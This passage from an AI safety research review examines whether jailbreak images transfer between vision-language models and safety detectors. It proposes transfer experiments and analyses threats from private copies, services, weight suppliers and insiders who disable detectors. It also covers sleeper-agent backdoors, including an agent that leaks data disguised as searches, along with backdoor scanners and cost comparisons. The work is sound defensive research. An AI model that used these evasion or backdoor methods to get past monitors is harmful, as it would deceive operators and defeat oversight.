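Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) provide direct evidence about multimodal detectors in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, though their attack aimed to cause false alarms rather than evade detection. They tried to make guard models reject ordinary requests by altering separate sets of harmless images for each of four multimodal guards, then tested the images on all four. The images caused false alarms 75.6% to 85.9% of the time on the guard they were made for, but only 0.7% to 3.7% of the time on the others.

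Shi and colleagues attribute the difference to the guards' vision encoders. That is plausible, but the guards also differ in other ways, such as their training data. The attack also wasn't built to transfer. The researchers saw low transfer as useful to an attacker who runs a rival service and doesn't want to disrupt their own guard.

Attacks that hide jailbreaks may transfer at a different rate from attacks that cause false alarms. An image only has to look unsafe to the guard to cause a false alarm, but to hide a jailbreak it has to outweigh harmful text that the guard also processes. If the image has no effect on an unfamiliar guard, that guard may still flag the request because of its text.

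A detector offers much less protection when the attacker has a similar one to practice on, as Carlini and Wagner found with two separately trained copies of a detector for image classifiers. SelfGuard and JailDAM run on CLIP. Knowing which version they use gives an attacker much of what white-box access would, because the attacker can compute exact gradients through the encoder and has to guess only the smaller part that turns its features into a score.

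Success on several detectors can also look like transfer when it isn't. Alotaibi and Ahmed optimised a set of text prompts against each of several safeguards, then tried every set on all of them. Excluding one guard model, the prompts succeeded 71.7% of the time against the safeguard they were made for and 69.5% of the time against the others, which looks like nearly perfect transfer.

Prompts optimised against the guard model succeeded against it only 3% of the time. The same prompts succeeded 76% to 78% of the time against five other safeguards, and 78% of the time with no safeguard at all. Those five safeguards stopped almost nothing, so the prompts could succeed against them without any transfer from the guard model. To measure transfer between detectors, a tester also needs to know how often prompts get through without being optimised against any detector.

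### Why the findings on models conflict

The choice of VLMs probably isn't the main reason. Cui and colleagues targeted newer VLMs than Schaeffer and colleagues did, but an older attack still failed on them. UMK, which optimises an image and text together, succeeded on 70% of AdvBench requests on Qwen2-VL but on an average of only 5% on the other VLMs, slightly below the 6% for requests with no attack. The unconstrained image in the table also lost most of its effect on two of the four unseen VLMs. These results are close to what Schaeffer and colleagues found.

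Tight limits on the pixels don't explain the failures either, because Schaeffer and colleagues let their images change freely. Too much freedom may even have been the problem. They estimate that an image of that size has about 10^2,000,000 possible sets of pixel values, so an optimiser can easily find one that exploits a single VLM, or eight at once, but doesn't work on others. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that constraints might help, and Cui and colleagues' results support this. Their constrained image developed patterns resembling letters, which many kinds of VLM learn to read.

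The effect of limits may differ for other kinds of attack. In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, looser limits greatly increased how often commercial models misread the attack images. Making a model misidentify an object is a different task from making it give a harmful answer, so a high transfer rate for one doesn't imply a high rate for the other.

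Evidence is mixed on whether a shared encoder helps attacks transfer. Yang and colleagues think their image worked on many VLMs because developers rely on similar visual representations. But Schaeffer and colleagues found no transfer between VLMs with the same encoder, and Cui and colleagues found some between VLMs from separate families. So a shared encoder isn't enough for transfer and may not be necessary. It may help more when the attack targets the encoder's output, as in *Jailbreak in pieces*, because a different projector or language model can undo an attack that targets the final text.

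How success was judged and the lack of baselines explain part of the conflict. Niu and colleagues claimed that attacks transfer, but they counted an attack as successful if the answer didn't begin with one of a list of refusals, so even nonsense would count. They also reported no success rates without the attack. When Schaeffer and colleagues later examined the claim, they gave one of Niu and colleagues' example prompts to the same VLM with no image, and the answer was nearly identical.

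A baseline can change a result considerably. On SafeBench, another set of harmful requests, Cui and colleagues' attack averaged 71% on unseen VLMs, but those VLMs already answered 41% of the requests without it. A fairer measure of transfer is the gain on the target divided by the gain on the source:

T = (a_target − b_target) / (a_source − b_source)

where a is the success rate with the attack and b is the rate without it. For Cui and colleagues' attack, T is 0.48 on SafeBench and 0.64 on AdvBench. Dividing the raw success rates would give 0.87 and 0.72. The remaining gain isn't just a lenient judge, because a second grader, which rates how specific and convincing answers are from 0 to 1, raised its average for GLM-4.1V from 0.02 to 0.19 on AdvBench and for Qwen2.5-VL from 0.02 to 0.27.

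Most likely, ordinary gradient attacks on images rarely transfer between models, better-designed ones sometimes do, and some reports exaggerate transfer by counting harmful answers that the models would have given without the attack.

### An experiment on joint transfer

Yang and colleagues come closest to testing joint transfer. Their full attack, which combines several methods, succeeded 58.5% of the time across 17 VLMs, and they designed it to get past content filters as well as refusals. But it alters both text and images, so the result doesn't show whether an image made with one system's gradients can defeat another system's VLM and detector.

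To find out, testers could give attackers one VLM and one detector with full access to both. The attackers would make an image for each harmful request, using a fixed number of steps, once with a limit of 16 levels out of 255 and once with no limit. They would then hand over the images, and someone else would run them on four systems:

| VLM | Detector | What joint success measures |
|---|---|---|
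| Attackers' own | Attackers' own | Strength of the white-box attack |
| Unseen | Attackers' own | Model transfer |
| Attackers' own | Hidden | Detector transfer |
| Unseen | Hidden | Joint transfer |

The attackers should learn nothing about the unseen VLM or the hidden detector until the images are final. Otherwise they could adapt the images to the replies, and the test would no longer measure transfer alone. A later round could allow 10 or 100 submissions per request to show how much feedback helps.

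Testers can move a detector with its own encoder from one VLM to another unchanged, but they would have to recalibrate a detector that reads the VLM's hidden states. They should set each detector's threshold to give the same low false-positive rate on ordinary requests. They could learn which component matters for transfer by testing on several unseen VLMs, including one that shares only its encoder with the attackers' VLM and one that shares only its language model.

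Testers should also run each request, with the text unchanged, with no image, with an ordinary photograph and with an image optimised without regard to any detector. Two judges should score the answers, and people should check a sample. The images should go through whatever compression or resizing a hosted service would apply. In Shi and colleagues' test, JPEG compression reduced success on the attacked guard from 78.4% to 71.2%, and smoothing the image reduced it to 61.4%.

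About 600 requests per condition would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between joint success rates of 2% and 5%. Competitions could supply the attackers. Ying and colleagues suggest adding a defence track to future versions of ATLAS, and hidden detectors from that track could protect the hidden model.

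## When does an attacker with the weights still need to evade detection?

The argument that an attacker with full access would do better to change the model than to evade detection assumes that they can alter the copy they are attacking. This holds only in some deployments.

| Situation | What the attacker can change | Main threat | What a detector can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private copy of an open-weight model | Everything | Removal of refusals | Nothing, because the attacker needn't run one |
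| Another company's service built on public weights | Only the input | Evasion | Flag the attack, if it withstands an attacker with similar gradients |
| Supplier whose weights others deploy | The weights, before the operator receives them | A backdoor | Possibly flag triggered requests or harmful answers |
| Insider who controls the serving system | The weights, the detector and the code | Disabling the detector | Nothing once it is off |

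### A private copy

People remove the safety training from open models on a large scale. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identified 3,471 original models of this kind on Hugging Face, the main public repository for model weights, between January 2024 and March 2026. Other users had repackaged each one 2.4 times on average. An earlier search, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), found 11,598 among more than 700,000 language models, with an average of 15,461 downloads each. The totals probably differ because the two studies searched and counted differently.

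Not all of these users are attackers. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* found 1,643 GitHub applications that use such models and classified 25% of them as explicitly malicious. But the figures show that many people modify the model or download an already modified one when nobody has to run a detector.

The only technical obstacle for an attacker with the weights is how well they resist retraining. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Apparent resistance can also be misleading. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) took a model without safety-focused pretraining and, with few resources, gave it the same resistance as a model with such pretraining by changing only the mathematical form of the weights. *TamperBench*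 (2026) offers a common test, with nine tampering attacks on 21 models, but developers of leading open models rarely publish such results.

### A service built on public weights

An attacker with the weights has reason to attack a company's service if it offers something their altered private copy lacks, such as greater ability, private documents or tools that act on other systems. The attacker can't change the weights the company runs, so evasion is the relevant threat.

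Companies usually fine-tune a public model before deploying it, which may stop attacks made on the original from working. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this on Qwen2-VL in *Simulated Ensemble Attack*. An image made with an ordinary gradient method, with no limit on its pixels, worked on 98.78% of harmful requests to the original 7-billion-parameter VLM. After the researchers fine-tuned the whole VLM on safety data, the same image never worked.

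They then optimized an image to succeed while random noise altered the vision encoder's weights at every step, to imitate unknown fine-tuning. They also added wording that told the model how to begin its answer. Together, the image and wording succeeded on 86.54% of requests to the same fine-tuned VLM. Success fell to 1.92% without the noise and 17.69% without the added wording.

Wang and colleagues counted an answer as harmful if it contained the requested opening and no refusal phrases, so some useless answers would count as harmful. However, in a separate test without the added wording, the image raised the share of toxic continuations from 5.35% to 49.46%. The method transferred poorly to GPT-4o and even to Qwen2.5-VL, so it mainly threatens services whose base model the attacker can identify. None of the tests included a detector.

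Text attacks carry over in a similar way. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned eight open chat models on five tasks each. GCG prompts made on the original models succeeded on an average of 9.4% to 39.6% of requests to the fine-tuned versions, depending on the model. Their own method succeeded on 62.6% to 89.0%, and on all eight models it did better than GCG run with the fine-tuned version's own weights.

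Tan and colleagues' attacker retrains private copies of the public model, sees which jailbreaks still work, and looks for hidden-state features those jailbreaks share. The attacker still needs jailbreak inputs, and changing the weights helps craft better ones. However, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned both the practice copies and the targets themselves, and a company's training might differ more from the attacker's.

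An operator in this position should test its detector against an attacker who has the base model's gradients. If the detector is also public, the attacker should have the detector's gradients too. A private detector that reads the fine-tuned model's hidden states is harder to practise on, but the similarity between the base and fine-tuned models that lets jailbreaks transfer may also help inputs evade the detector.

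### A supplier of weights

When the attacker supplies the weights, the most relevant threat is a backdoor. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes "sleeper agents", backdoored models that pass standard safety evaluations but respond to cues as ordinary as the current year.

The operator then calibrates its detector on a model that already contains the backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that, in backdoored versions of Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, adding the trigger to a harmful prompt made its hidden states resemble those of benign prompts. A detector that measures distance from benign examples could therefore miss the requests that the backdoor unlocks. Zhou and colleagues argue that having to make hidden states look normal during a malicious answer severely constrains an attacker, but they did not test this. A supplier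 who trains the weights may meet that constraint much more easily than someone who can only choose inputs.

More encouragingly, MacDiarmid and colleagues showed in 2024 that linear probes could pick out triggered inputs to a sleeper agent with an AUROC above 99%. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the data used to fit the probes contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. This is compatible with the Llama-2 and Qwen2.5 results, where triggered prompts looked benign but remained clearly separate from the same prompts without the trigger, so the hidden states still contained a usable signal. An operator would need a probe for this signal in addition to a jailbreak detector, and would have to test the probe at a low false-positive rate.

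Checking a model's actions avoids the problem of misleading hidden states. The backdoor in *SilentCall* (2026) makes an AI agent send data to an outsider when the system date is in 2026. The proposed defence inspects the agent's tool calls as they happen and needs neither the weights nor the training data. Checking actions doesn't guarantee detection, however. In related work that *SilentCall* cites, two existing guardrail products failed to stop a backdoored agent that disguised its leaks as ordinary searches for information.

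### An insider

An insider who controls the serving code can skip the detector, raise its threshold or exempt a single account. This takes less work than planting a backdoor and makes evasion unnecessary, so a more accurate detector would not help. An insider who can replace the weights but not the code is in much the same position as a supplier and may still have to get requests past the detector.

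An operator can check for a disabled detector by regularly sending known jailbreaks through the live system. This would quickly reveal a detector that was off for everyone, but a narrow exemption is harder to find. If the insider exempts one account in 10,000 and the operator tests 1,000 accounts at random, the chance of testing an exempt account is only about 10%. Requiring a second person to approve changes to the code and threshold would probably be more effective.

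### An illustrative cost comparison

Suppose an attacker could take either route, and that evasion takes a new text search for every request. Changing the model becomes cheaper when the number of requests passes

N = (M + A) / (E − R)

M is the cost of altering the weights, A is the cost of getting write access, E is the cost of one search, and R is the cost of disguising each request from the detector after the change.

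Nasr and colleagues count 256,000 evaluations in a standard GCG search for one suffix. Suppose, using invented prices, that a GPU costs $3 an hour and runs 300,000 evaluations in that time, so each search costs $2.56. Suppose also that altering the weights costs $50 and that requests to the altered model need no disguise. If each request to the original model needs its own search, altering the weights becomes cheaper from the 20th request when write access is free. If access costs $10,000, in bribes or the work of breaking in, altering them becomes cheaper after about 3,900 requests.

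The result depends heavily on how hard the search is. Derya and Sunar's attack on JBShield needed only about 40 steps on average. At 512 evaluations per step, that would cost about $0.20 per request and raise the break-even points to 245 and about 49,000 requests.

A universal image changes the comparison more, because the attacker also pays for the search only once. Cui and colleagues optimised their image for 1,300 steps at 7.55 seconds each on an H100, a high-end GPU. That takes about 2.7 hours and costs $8.18 at the price assumed here. Together with the added wording, the image worked on 81.59% of 315 new requests to the same VLM they had used to make it. An attacker satisfied with that success rate would never recover the extra cost of changing the model.

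An attacker who wanted every request answered could run a text search for each of the 18.41% of requests on which the image failed. If those searches always worked, evasion would cost $8.18 upfront plus an average of $0.47 per request. Changing the model would then become cheaper than evasion after 89 requests if access were free, or after about 21,300 if access cost $10,000.

However, this image did not have to get past a detector, and the universal patches that Wei and colleagues optimised against JRS-Rem gained little or nothing. The image mainly helps an attacker who has the weights of the target or a close relative. GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 26% of requests with the image and 24% with no attack, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate fell from 30% with no attack to 20% with the image. An operator who discovered the image could also block it for every user, although a replacement might cost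 the attacker only another $8.

Both routes may take more effort than necessary. Xu and colleagues note that attacks that rewrite whole prompts need fewer queries and less computation than token-by-token searches. Zhou and colleagues likewise describe template jailbreaks as needing few resources and backdoors as needing many, because a backdoor requires access to the training pipeline. If a few rewritten prompts get past both the model and the detector, the attacker does not need gradients or write access.

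The risk of discovery can matter more to an attacker than the computation required. If the operator usually finds altered weights within 1,000 requests, an attacker who needs 3,900 to break even will usually lose money. An insider who is caught may also lose their job or be prosecuted, while someone searching for an attack on a private copy runs no such risk until they send the result.

### Can the operator find the change?

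The simplest check is a checksum, a short value computed from the weights file. If the method is secure, any change to the weights will almost certainly change the checksum. A digital signature also confirms who issued the file. Together, they let an operator detect whether someone has replaced the weights since the supplier signed them.

Integrity checks on the model file miss a backdoor that was already there when the supplier signed it. They also miss bit flips in the running model's memory. An insider might also disable the checks, but the operator can reduce this last risk by having people outside the serving team run them on a separate machine.

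The checks also have to cover components outside the language model. The attacker in *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) can't alter the language model and instead changes a sparse autoencoder, a small network attached to one of the model's layers. For a VLM with a detector, an operator should also check the vision encoder, the projector, and the detector's weights, stored examples and threshold.

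An operator with no trusted copy of the model for comparison can scan the weights for signs of a backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes three signs. Backdoored models tend to reveal some of the data used to plant the backdoor, process the trigger largely separately from the rest of the prompt, and often respond to an incomplete trigger. The scanner extracts memorised text from the model, tests fragments of it for these signs and returns a ranked list of possible triggers.

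*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner identified 36 of 41 models with fixed-response backdoors and flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 21%. Even if the rate were 1%, and one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, only about 8% of the scanner's flags would be correct. That may be acceptable for a company checking a few models before deployment, but a repository with hundreds of thousands of models would have to investigate many false alarms.

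A backdoor that unlocks jailbreaks is also harder for Microsoft's scanner to find, because the model's answer changes with each request. Microsoft found that triggers with varied responses were more difficult to reconstruct. It has not tried the scanner on multimodal models, where the trigger could be a pattern in an image that a search through memorised text might never find.

Another scanner gives investigators a clue instead of the exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model whose jailbreak backdoor responds to lines from *Romeo and Juliet*. The scanner suggested prompts in which the model plays an archaic character, but none of them activated the backdoor. An operator who tried only those prompts and watched for harmful answers might wrongly conclude that the model was safe.

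### Does later training remove it?

Many deployed models have had further training. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that models produced by supervised fine-tuning accounted for 21% of Hugging Face downloads and models produced by continued pretraining for 16%. An attacker who changes the original weights can't be sure the change will survive this training.

Ordinary safety training does not reliably remove a backdoor. Microsoft recounts that Anthropic tried several kinds of safety training on its sleeper agents and the hidden behaviour persisted. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that targeted latent adversarial training improved removal in the models tested, even without knowledge of the trigger. This method trains a model to behave well while its hidden states are perturbed. An attacker may therefore have good reason to expect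 a backdoor to survive routine fine-tuning, but less reason to expect it to survive specialised training.

Finding the internal features that signal a trigger doesn't necessarily show how to remove the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied backdoors that make a model switch language. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but turning them off rarely stopped the switch, while turning off certain others suppressed it. An operator who turns off a suspicious feature should therefore retest the model with the trigger, if it is known.

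Later training can also help an attacker. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned only the language model of Qwen2-VL on general data, the share of harmful requests it didn't refuse rose from 0.38% to 45.38%, even without an attack. An operator who retrains a model to try to remove a backdoor should check that it still refuses harmful requests, then recalibrate any detector that reads its hidden states.

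### What would settle the matter

The counts of uncensored models show what people do with private copies, which they can change easily and with little risk. They provide little evidence about attackers who face a detector on someone else's system. To study those attackers, researchers would need operators to publish incident data that records what access the attacker had, whether they could have changed the weights or code, which route they took and how the operator found out. The data would still miss successful attacks that nobody noticed, and a well-made backdoor may be more likely to go unnoticed than thousands of strange prompts.

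A controlled comparison could fill part of the gap by giving two teams the same VLM, detector, harmful requests and budget. One team could read all the weights but only craft inputs, including universal images. The other could alter the VLM but not the detector, and a stated amount would be deducted from its budget for write access. A third group would act as the operator, checking files, scanning for backdoors, reviewing flags and retraining the model on a normal schedule.

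The testers should count how many unflagged harmful answers each team obtains before the operator discovers that team, and repeat the contest for 10, 1,000 and 100,000 requests. They should also vary the price of access, since nobody knows what real attackers pay. If the team that alters the VLM wins only when access is nearly free, evasion by an attacker who can read everything would remain a realistic threat to most hosted services. If the altering team wins even at high prices, operators should spend more of their testing budget on altered models.
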